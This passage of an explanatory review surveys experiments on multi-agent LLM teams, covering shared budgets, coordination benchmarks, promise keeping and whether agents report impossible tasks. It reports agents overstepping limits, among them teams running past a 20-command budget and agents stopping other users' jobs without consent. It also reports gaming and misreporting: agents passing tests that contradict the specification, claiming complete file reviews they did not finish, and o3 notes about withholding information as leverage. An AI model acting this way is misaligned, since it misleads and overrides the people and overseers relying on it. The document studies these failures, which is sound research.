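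- Coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do.

Only the first substantially closed the gap on the sepsis task, and it didn't work on every model. Making every coder responsible told more agents they had a duty and let them change each other's modules, but the teams still did worse than the single agent. Diffusion of responsibility would explain this, because a coder that shares a duty with seven others has less reason to act on it.

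Timing might also explain it. Coders working in parallel cannot test the whole program until the other modules exist, and by then they may have finished their own task. A safety lead's task isn't complete until the whole program works. To help separate the two explanations, an experiment could make every coder responsible but have the harness wake one of them at the end to test the program.

For the safety document, the manager wrote down what the system had to do to be safe before dividing up the work, and gave this to all the coders. The average result improved by about 15 points, even though the coders didn't test the program or discover harm any more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made coders more cautious within their own modules. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were prompted to consider the safety of the whole system.

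A program can also score high on safety without being good, since one that treats everybody catches every case of sepsis. On Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6, teams with a safety lead beat the single agent by 15 to 19 points on cases caught, presumably at greater expense. Nobody on these teams was in charge of the budget. Making one agent responsible for a shared goal may push the team towards that goal and away from a competing one.

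### Where diffusion explains less

The second programming task was a news recommender that had to attract five million views while keeping misinformation to at most 5% of 50 articles. Neither goal was achievable with a full list of 50, because the 50 most-viewed articles drew only 4.3 million views and the test set contained only 45 genuine articles.

Single agents scored 12.4 points higher on safety than ordinary teams. Adding a safety lead closed 1.5 points of this gap, adding the document closed 5.3, and adding both closed 8.5. Testing, discovery and repair accounted for 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. On average, agents in ordinary teams discovered harm in 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap here, about 3 points, although it had the largest on the sepsis task.

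In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients, and a language model judged how ethical the proposals were. On Opus 4.1, teams scored lower than a single agent, but adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised their scores above the single agent's. However, the comparison excludes runs without a scored proposal, which in one condition with Sonnet 4.6 removed 124 of the single agent's 150 runs. If many of those were refusals, the comparison omits the single agent's most cautious behaviour.

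Srinivasan and colleagues' results are good evidence that teams of capable models can neglect shared duties, and that on the sepsis task a named owner with authority over the whole program usually helped. The results don't show how often such neglect occurs, because the researchers tested only Claude models, on tasks where earlier work had already found teams to be less safe.

### Twenty commands for the whole team

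Agents can also neglect a duty as simple as keeping count. In one TeamBench task, the planner, executor and verifier together may run no more than 20 commands. Heng gave this task to teams running on GPT-6 Sol and compared several ways of keeping them within the limit, testing each way five times.

Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using between 57 and 72 commands, about three times their allowance. Each command may have been sensible, since checking a file or repeating a failed test is normal work, but no agent was responsible for tracking the total.

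Heng then showed the agents a live count of the commands used. This lowered the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit of 20. Finally, the harness blocked any command after the 20th. All five teams stopped at exactly 20 and completed 0.874 of the task on average, about the same as the ordinary teams' 0.860.

Heng explains the problem with a proof that agents cannot protect a shared budget by each checking only their own spending. If two agents share an unspent budget of 10, each can decide to spend 6, which is within the budget, but together they spend 12. Missing information cannot be the whole explanation, though, because teams also overshot when the count was visible. Two agents acting at the same moment might overshoot by one or two commands, but half of these teams used at least 29, so some agents must have continued after the counter passed 20. They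 may have considered finishing the task more important, or assumed that stopping the team was another agent's job.

Even if one agent had stopped, the team might still have exceeded the limit. In this version of the task, both the executor and the verifier could run commands, so neither could keep the total at 20 if the other carried on. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) hold an agent responsible for an outcome only if the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did. They call responsibility diffused when more than one agent meets this condition. By their definition of responsibility, no agent in Heng's teams was responsible for the team exceeding the limit. The refusing harness gave a program control over the outcome.

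Another option is to divide the budget. If agent i may spend at most B_i, and the shares add up to the total B, then agents that keep to their own limits also keep to the shared one:

s_i ≤ B_i for every i, and Σ B_i = B, so Σ s_i ≤ B

Heng gave the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6, and the harness enforced both quotas. No team exceeded the limit, and teams completed 96.0% of the task on average. Reserving commands for the verifier could help because the executor can't use them all before the verifier runs its tests, but it also means the executor can't use commands that the verifier doesn't need. Heng doesn't claim that quotas beat a shared limit, because the shared-limit runs also had to pass a stricter sign-off check.

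Five runs per arrangement, on one task with one model, is very little evidence. Violations occurred in 4 of the 5 runs with the visible count and in none with the refusing harness. The p-value for this difference is 0.024 on the one-sided test that Heng used and about 0.048 on a two-sided test. The refusing harness prevents a 21st command by design, but it is much less certain how often agents ignore a visible count and how much work they lose when the harness stops them.

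### Choosing a remedy

These experiments suggest that dividing work by title can leave some requirements unassigned. Each agent has its own part, but some requirements, such as the total number of commands or the safety of the assembled program, apply only to the parts in combination. Unless someone also assigns those requirements, the team can break them even when every agent does its own part competently.

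The three remedies suit different requirements. Enforcement is the most reliable when a program can measure what matters, but it is useless if the program measures something else. In Heng's first attempt, the harness counted entries in the task's internal ledger instead of commands, so the limit had no effect and teams issued between 22 and 67 commands. Even a correct limit doesn't make agents sparing with commands. In the later runs, agents attempted between 1 and 32 more commands after reaching it.

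Displaying the state is easy and can improve behaviour, as the fall from 70 commands to 29 suggests. But every agent can still treat the limit as somebody else's concern, so a display is not enough for a developer who cannot tolerate any violation.

Naming an owner makes most sense when a requirement takes judgement to meet. No simple counter can detect that requirements 4 and 11 conflict, so the notes service would need an agent whose job is to compare the whole specification with the whole program. That agent would need access to both, and the authority to stop work or change other agents' files. Calling it "safety lead" would not provide these things. Srinivasan and colleagues supplied the duty and the authority along with the title.

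No study has compared a named owner with enforcement on the same problem. Heng's teams included a planner and a verifier, but neither had the job of guarding the budget. Testing a team whose verifier must track the total and tell the others to stop at 20 would show whether an agent can protect the limit when that is clearly its job.

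## Whether agents share information and keep agreements

An agent responsible for a shared requirement still depends on its teammates to tell it what they are doing and to do what they said. Suppose the planner of the notes service has promised the developer that it will hold the restore task until the customer answers. The developer can plan around that promise only if the planner keeps it, and the planner will know when to release the task only if somebody passes on the customer's answer. Experiments usually test information sharing and promise keeping together, because most agreements between agents concern who will change what in their shared work.

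### Two features in the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Both agents start from the same version of a library, and each adds a different feature. They work on separate copies of the code, and neither can see the other's edits or the description of the other's feature, but they can message each other at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

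Khatua and colleagues wrote and tested a joint solution for every group of features, so the two features can always coexist. But in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions conflict when merged, so it is risky for the agents to ignore each other.

For comparison, a single agent implemented both features. These percentages follow from the published counts:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
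|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of agents using the two leading models succeed 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent. The counts show a slightly smaller drop, with 42% fewer successes for GPT-5 and 45% fewer for Claude. All five models date from 2025.

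*CooperBench* gave its agents numbers instead of job titles, and its prompt told them to share their approach early, agree on who would edit which lines, and send a summary before finishing. It therefore tests how well agents share information when instructed to, which should be easier than doing so without being told.

### Messages about where, but not what

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. To measure the benefit, Khatua and colleagues ran the same tasks without messaging. The next table gives success rates with an ordinary merge and after two automatic repair steps. The first step keeps both agents' lines wherever they conflict, and the second uses a small model to clean up what is left.

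| Model | Ordinary merge, no messages | Ordinary merge, messages | After repairs, no messages | After repairs, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |

Khatua and colleagues conclude that messages reduce merge conflicts but do not make pairs more successful. This is true of the final scores, but the repair steps fix many of the conflicts that messages would have prevented. Without those repairs, messages would have raised GPT-5's score by 6.5 points and Claude's by 4.5.

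Pairs of agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for other pairs, and this difference held at nearly every level of difficulty. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned line numbers more often and asked fewer questions per plan. These are correlations, and an agent may ask more questions because it is already having difficulty.

In one failed run, two agents talked at length and still missed what mattered. Their task was to extend a filter in Jinja2, a library for filling in text templates. The filter sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first agent had to add a case_sensitive option, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" are different cities. It had to be off by default, to match the library's sort filter. The second agent had to add a reverse option, which lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the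 same few lines at the top of the function.

The agents exchanged 10 messages with more than 3,000 words. The first agent announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230, and the second replied that it would wait. The first then told the second to put its option right after case_sensitive. But waiting could not help, because the first agent's option would never appear in the second agent's copy of the code. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent wrote both options itself and reported in its status message that case_sensitive was on by default. The first agent had mentioned that case_sensitive should match the sort filter, but it didn't correct the second agent's report, and the task failed.

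Closed-loop communication would have caught the mistake, since the misunderstanding was written out in the status message. The prompt may have contributed to the failure. The agents discussed what they were instructed to discuss, and the prompt has several sentences about line ranges and merge conflicts but none about agreeing on names, defaults or behaviour.

### Broken commitments and wrong expectations

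Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner could not check. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

In one run where two agents' work overlapped, one agent warned its partner not to add a section that it was already writing, because the two versions would conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merged program kept the partner's version, which was wrong. In another run, an agent promised to add two parameters to a function and later reported that it had added both. The merged program had only one, and it crashed when a test used the other.

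The order of the three causes is uncertain, because with 50 runs the 95% interval for broken commitments is about 21% to 46%. The three causes add up to 100%, but ordinary coding mistakes probably played a part too, since a GPT-5 agent working alone failed more than half of the tasks. The 32% figure for broken commitments doesn't measure how often agents break their promises, because nobody counted the promises they kept.

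Some successful pairs divided the work in ways that failed pairs mostly did not. They agreed on who would handle which part, split a file into blocks, or settled a disagreement by choosing between fully specified options. Khatua and colleagues describe all this as unprompted, but the prompt tells agents to divide files into separate line ranges. Agreeing on who would handle which part is a better example of spontaneous teamwork, because agents could reassign the two features between themselves and nothing in the prompt suggested doing so. These cases stood out because both agents explicitly confirmed the split. Khatua and colleagues call them rare and give no count.

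### When helping costs nothing

Pairs in *CooperBench* may fail because coordinating two sets of edits is hard. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that difficulty. Ten agents running on the same model hold 100 pieces of business data between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can send as many pieces as they like at no cost and keep their own copies. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and nothing for helping, but the prompt tells everyone to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate.

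The best strategy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit every finished task. A script that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17%), the weaker o3-mini completed 103 (50%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most, with 161 (79%). Across the eight models, scores on a general chatbot ranking hardly correlated with performance (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). Eight models are too few to show that capability makes no difference, and the result doesn't show that more capable models are less cooperative.

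A low score could mean that agents won't send what others need, or that they can't work out what to request and when to submit. Yadav and colleagues separated these by automating one half of the exchange at a time:

- **Automatic requests:** The harness asks every holder for every missing piece, and the agents decide whether to answer. If output stays low, the agents are probably not sending.
- **Automatic answers:** The harness truthfully answers every request, and the agents decide what to request and when to submit. If output stays low, the agents are not managing their own work.

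| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures clearly came from inability, since its agents did well when the harness made the requests and badly when they had to make their own. The o3 agents showed the opposite pattern, and their private notes also suggest that they were unwilling to share information. A keyword search found talk of withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

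It is doubtful that o3-mini withholds information, although Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that do. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the harness sent the agents' requests for them, even though the agents decided whether to answer in both conditions. Without automation, it had answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding. The harness requests every missing piece from every agent that holds it in every round, so the agents may have had more messages than they could handle.

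Even o3's failure was only partly due to withholding information. When requests were automatic, its agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they had every piece. Selfishness can't explain the unsubmitted tasks, because an agent that doesn't submit a finished task loses its own $10,000.

### Instructions and small payments

Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first added duty instructions to the prompt, telling agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as they can. The second paid an agent $1,000 for each piece of information it shared. The instructions should help more if agents have accepted the goal but haven't worked out the steps, and the payment should help more if they know the steps but see no reason to take them.

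The o3 agents fit this account. They went from 34 tasks to 63 with the instructions and to 100 with the payment, still only half of the script's total. GPT-5-mini is an exception. It had looked unwilling in the first experiment, but it gained more from the instructions (from 79 tasks to 157) than from the payment (137). One of the three instructions is to send what others request, so the instructions can change an agent's willingness as well as its competence.

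o3 may also have held back for the simpler reason that it expected to lose any information it sent. The prompt describes sending as a way to "transfer" information and never mentions that the sender keeps a copy. One of o3's notes reads "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." This belief would give o3 a reason to hold back even if it wanted the group to do well. It could have noticed its mistake, because pieces it had sent stayed on its own list. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that senders keep a copy, with no payment, would show how much of o3's reluctance came from this false belief.

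The prompt also included a table comparing each agent's earnings with its rivals'. When Yadav and colleagues hid this table, along with public messages and the agents' earlier notes, o3 completed 22% more tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer. The table may have encouraged competition, but the messages and notes included information that helps agents coordinate.

### Asking before acting on a peer's work

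Agents increasingly interact with agents that work for somebody else. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that serves every user with teams in which each agent serves its own user and all the agents draw on one limited resource. The models were Qwen3.8-max, the sol and terra versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small to run all their computing jobs. Any agent can stop or shrink any job, including another user's. Teams running on Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. The coordinator, a single agent that knew everyone's needs, achieved 64%.

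Paliskara and colleagues counted how often an agent shut down a peer's job without getting agreement or giving notice. The GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether there had been agreement, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's, so they could have been biased towards the Claude models. Sonnet 5's low count may also be partly due to inactivity, since only 10% of its agents in teams of sixteen ever did anything.

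Runs in which agents interfered usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, which makes sense because shutting down an unimportant job frees money for an important one. A measure of the group's total output would therefore reward the interference, though the job's owner probably wouldn't consider it teamwork. The agents also had no common goal, so under theories of joint commitment, the interference would not count as breaking one. A developer who wants agents to ask first could have the harness block any attempt to stop a job until its owner's agent agrees.

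#### Messages that arrive too late

In another environment, agents fill a shared food order or make a group booking, and one user has a particular request, such as having only a side dish. With four of the models, in 94% to 99% of completed runs, the request either came from the ordering agent's own user or had been sent to that agent by other agents. But only 47% to 67% of them had the request in the agent's input when it placed the order. The order matched the request in 56% to 68% of runs where the request was in the input, and in 19% to 36% of runs where it was not.

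These agents shared the information, but the harness delivered it too late. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with and without a check that blocks an order while the agent has unread messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the teammate's request in 73% of reruns with the check and 46% without it. For Sonnet 5 teams, the figures were 62% and 30%. Letting only a lead agent place the order made no difference. Someone reading a log that showed only the sent message and the wrong order would probably have concluded that the agent ignored its teammate.

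But some agents had the information and still didn't act on it. In a third environment, agents must move a routine appointment to book an urgent patient into a full clinic. When Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time in the harder scenarios, the acting agent had all the relevant facts in 57% of cases. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on news from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The agents evidently could do this but needed to be told that it was their job.

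### Who can cancel a promise

Suppose the reviewer tells the planner that it needn't hold the restore task any longer. The planner made that promise to the developer, so it should check with the developer before releasing the task. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether models follow this rule. (Gilbert's walkers could not end their joint commitment without each other's agreement, but here the person to whom the agent made the promise can release it alone.)

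They write a promise as c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, meaning that agent A owes person y the action α once condition φ holds. The people with standing, that is, the power to cancel the promise, are

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : the operator's policy lets z release c}

Under this definition, standing does not depend on rank. A manager has it only if the policy grants it, and a junior colleague has it if y put them in charge of the matter.

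In each test, an assistant in a workplace chat has promised someone to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda is final. Somebody then cancels the request, and after some unrelated messages the condition is met. The assistant can make two mistakes. It can drop the promise because someone without the authority to cancel it said to, or carry it out after a valid cancellation. (Agents also promise things they can't do, which is a separate failure.) The table shows the results without a policy on who can cancel. In the last column, the person who made the request cancels it, and a bystander then tells the assistant to go ahead anyway.

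| Model | Dropped promise that nobody cancelled | Dropped promise without standing or checking | Carried out released promise | Obeyed bystander's "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 67% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 53% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 32% | 67% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 58% | 21% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 4% | 72% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 28% | 0% | 8% |

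The first column is the baseline for the second. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so it was mostly forgetting them rather than obeying the wrong person. The average for gpt-6.1-sol combines two cases in which it behaved differently. It dropped the promise in 83% of runs after a colleague cancelled it directly, but when the colleague only hinted at cancelling, it checked with the person it had promised in 92% of runs.

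Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged a cancellation with words like "Understood", then lost track of it and booked the room anyway a few messages later. The larger model in the same family, Qwen3.8-27B, almost never made this mistake, but it accepted cancellations from almost anyone.

#### A rule and a record

Wei and colleagues found that these two mistakes need different remedies. One paragraph explaining who can cancel a promise reduced wrongly dropped promises from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% for gpt-6.1-sol. It hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B, which still carried out 62% of released promises. For gpt-6-luna, the share of released promises carried out rose from 21% to 49%.

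In the next test, the models could keep a ledger of their promises, which the harness displayed after every message. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6% of the promises it had been released from, down from 67%, and Gemma carried out 4%, down from 53%. But without the paragraph about who can cancel a promise, the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of cases and then acted on them. With both the ledger and the paragraph, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone.

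An incomplete record can also lead an agent to carry out promises it no longer owes. When Wei and colleagues supplied an accurate note of each promise and whom the agent owed it to, but not whether it was still in force, Gemma carried out more of the promises it had been released from than before (74%). The note still showed a commitment as open after the person had cancelled it. A planner's task list that shows "restore task on hold for the developer" could cause the same trouble if nothing updates it.

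The chats were scripted, the assistants served people rather than other agents, and most models ran with reasoning turned off. Turning it on made the smaller models better at remembering a release, but also more likely to accept one from the wrong person.

### Missing skill or missing disposition

An agent that fails to share information or keep an agreement may lack either the skill or the inclination to coordinate. Its behavior can look the same in both cases, so experiments that change one factor at a time give better evidence.

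Paying agents to share information tests whether they lacked the inclination to share, because an agent that shares when paid must already have been able to. A lack of inclination is therefore the most natural explanation for much of o3's result, unless o3 held back because it thought it would lose what it sent. The test is less informative when payment doesn't increase sharing, since the agent may be unable to share more or indifferent to the money.

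Giving agents a ledger or making them read their messages tests whether they lacked the skill to cooperate, because neither gives them a new reason to do so. The small models that kept their agreements once they had a ledger were willing all along, and so were many of the agents that honoured a request once they had read it. Even "missing skill" is too harsh a description of the second group's failure, because the harness had let them place orders without reading their messages.

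Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested coordination in a survival game where agents have an incentive to coordinate, because those that take part receive the reward. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same target at once, or one agent to promptly finish what another has started. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available coordination reward without any training on the game, about the same as the 17.6% earned by specialised agents after a billion steps of training.

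Tessera and colleagues removed communication, memory and reasoning in turn and found that communication contributed most to coordination. In *CooperBench*, by contrast, messages did not change the final success rate. A strong model can evidently coordinate by message when the task rewards it, although Gemini earned only 17.5% of the coordination reward. GPT-5.4 earned just 4.2%, despite earning nearly as much as Gemini on the rest of the game (11.8% against 13.8%). Since both models were offered the reward, GPT-5.4's low score more likely reflects a lack of skill than a lack of incentive.

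Teamwork depends partly on knowing when to coordinate. Gemma-4-31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when given only the basic rules of the game, and 8.8% when also given the coordination rules and cues about which targets needed a partner.

Some results fit neither explanation. After reading one paragraph about who can cancel a promise, gpt-6.1-sol consulted the right person, so it had the skill and was willing to use it. The clinic agents also booked far more patients once they were instructed to. These agents hadn't known that the duty was theirs, which is what people hope a role title will convey. Several of these experiments show agents neglecting such a duty until someone stated it explicitly, but none compared a role title with a neutral name.

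In *CooperBench*, skill seems the more likely problem, since the agents were told to coordinate and sent plenty of messages. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes models distrust claims they can't verify, which hurts teamwork when neither agent can see the other's code. Letting each agent read its partner's copy, without changing the prompt, would test this. If pairs then did nearly as well as a single agent, their failures would have come mostly from not seeing each other's code. If an agent read that its partner had already written a section and still wrote its own version, access to the code would not be enough.

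## Whether agents say that a task cannot be done

The pairs of agents in *CooperBench* could always have succeeded, because the researchers had checked that the two features could coexist. Better coordination can't rescue the notes service, where requirements 4 and 11 contradict each other. The most useful thing an agent can do there is say so. Theories of joint commitment derive this duty from the shared goal, and an agent can fail at any of four steps:

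1. It has to recognise that the goal is out of reach. The developer may check requirements 4 and 11 separately and find each of them reasonable.
2. It has to stop pursuing the goal. The developer may write in its notes that the two lines conflict and then build the restore function anyway.
3. It has to tell those who depend on the goal. The developer may leave out requirement 11 and report that the service is finished, or simply stop without a message.
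4. It has to agree with them on what to do next. The developer may promise to finish the work once the customer replies, although nothing will start it again when the reply arrives.

The chance of completing all four steps is a product:

P(all) = P(recognise) · P(stop | recognised) · P(tell | stopped) · P(agree | told)

An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes all four steps in only 41% of runs. A fix for one step may have no visible effect if agents mostly fail at an earlier one. For example, telling a developer agent to report conflicts doesn't help if it hasn't found any.

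Nearly all the evidence comes from agents that work alone and have only a user to tell.

### Recognising that no solution exists

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each task had a hidden formal model, so a program could check every plan. Ten tasks had no solution. In one delivery task, for instance, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city. The prompts explained how to declare a task unsolvable.

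The models said that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks (9%), and in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones. They were therefore almost always right when they said this, but their not saying it was weak evidence that the task could be done. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning planned well enough to solve 78% of the solvable tasks, but it recognised only three of the ten unsolvable ones.

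Models recognised the problem before acting in 22 cases, but 13 of these came from a single task where no robot gripper could pick up a ball, so even the first step was impossible. The conflict in the notes service is harder to see because each requirement looks achievable until an agent compares the two.

In 40 of the 360 attempts, a second call to the same model acted as a critic, similar to a reviewer agent, and reviewed each action before the agent took it. None of these attempts ended with the model recognising the problem, compared with 5 of 40 without the critic, though the difference could be due to chance. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not inspect anything itself. It also had to approve any declaration that a task was unsolvable, so it could block a correct one.

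These results probably understate what current agents can do. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 and excluded models trained for long reasoning. When agents acted step by step, any illegal action ended the attempt. About nine in ten of their misses ended that way, and some of those agents might have recognised later that the task could not be done.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, most of them newer, on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but a small change to one gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask for clarification. The agent passes a pair only if it does the original task and holds back on the changed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%.

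The category closest to the notes service is instructions with conflicting constraints. On average, models did the task correctly 90% of the time when there was no conflict, but refrained from doing it only 41% of the time when there was one. Opus 4.7 passed 69% of these pairs and GPT-5.4 only 19%. Models did much better when they lacked a necessary tool, perhaps because a missing tool is easier to notice than a contradiction between two sentences.

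Across all categories, a model that completed the first task in a pair was slightly less likely to hold back on the second. Better task performance alone therefore seems unlikely to produce agents that recognise when to stop. Language models generated the tasks and did most of the grading, but three people who each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs judged 94% to 98% of them well designed.

### Carrying on anyway

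Agents often continue a task after receiving evidence that it cannot be done. In the *AgentAbstain* tasks where the problem emerged partway through, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received the decisive information from a tool. In another task, seven models correctly pointed out that the instructions for rebooking a customer's flight contradicted each other, but only after they had cancelled the flight.

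In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents stop when a task cannot be done. They froze runs at a point where the agent's input already showed that the user's goal was unachievable, for example because the form lacked a field the user wanted filled in. Each model then chose the next action, and a language model judged that action as faithful (the agent reports the problem), hallucinated (it acts on something invented, such as a button that isn't there), or incomplete (it keeps looking without doing either).

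| Model | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 47% | 12% |

Zhang and colleagues published the first column. The other two columns can be calculated from their average scores by assuming that an incomplete action earns half marks, an assumption that fits the figures for all the models. Most of these models, all of which are now old, reported the problem in fewer than one case in seven. The judge agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time, and an agent that kept looking might have reported the problem a step later.

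Agents in both studies may have failed because they didn't understand the situation. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the problem easier for agents to find. They changed the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written specification or, in some versions, each other. The prompt told agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain what was wrong if they found a flawed test. No honest solution could pass the altered tests, so every pass meant that the agent had violated the specification or tampered with the tests.

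On realistic software projects with tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when a single test contradicted the specification, and 2.9% of the time on short programming problems with one altered test. The other runs were not all honest objections, because they include those in which the agent tried to pass the tests and failed.

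The wording of the prompt had a large effect on the short problems. GPT-5 passed contradictory tests 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict one that told it to stop and explain. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The strict prompt made less difference on the software projects, where agents work through many files. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

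An option to stop helped the OpenAI models more on these projects. By default, the harness answered every failed submission with feedback and required another attempt, so an agent that objected still had to continue. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run immediately. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1 improved much less.

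The flag combines an instruction, a permission and a protocol. The agents already had an instruction to stop, so much of the improvement probably came from adding an action that the harness treated as stopping. CAMEL's instruction to decline honestly has the same weakness as the strict prompt, because the conversation format still requires a solution.

The tests in *ImpossibleBench* are flawed, but the specification is sound, so an agent can resolve the conflict by following the specification. The developer of the notes service has no such guide, so it has to ask whether the customer would rather lose requirement 4 or requirement 11.

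### Stopping without telling anyone

An agent can stop and still leave everyone else uninformed. Liu and colleagues checked separately whether agents took the action they should have avoided and whether they said that anything was wrong. These are the results for the *AgentAbstain* tasks in which agents should have held back:

| | Said that something was wrong | Did not say so |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the action | 59.9% | 17.8% |
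| Took the action | 2.6% | 19.7% |

The agents in the 17.8% group did no damage, but a planner waiting for one of them would learn nothing and might restart it or assume that the work was finished. Kimi K2.5 fell into this group in 37.6% of its runs. The 2.6% group is small but worrying, because its agents claimed to have refrained from something they had done.

Reports of finished work can be just as misleading. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to say how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context window. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

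Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, with no sign that more capable models were more honest.

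Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was partial. In the notes service, if a reviewer never opened the page with requirement 11 but said so, the omission would do little harm because the planner could send it back to read the page. The planner would have no reason to do that if the reviewer reported a full review.

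In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents and prohibited others from doing so. Delegation led agents to cover more files. But when a review was incomplete, the final report failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The Claude models produced misleading reports more often when they delegated. The lead agent may not know what its subagents skipped, so the final report can omit these gaps without any agent having decided to hide them.

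All of these reviews were feasible, so the experiment shows how agents report unfinished work, not impossible work. The researchers made the scenarios demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. But an agent that won't admit to skipping a file it could have read seems unlikely to be more open about a requirement it couldn't meet.

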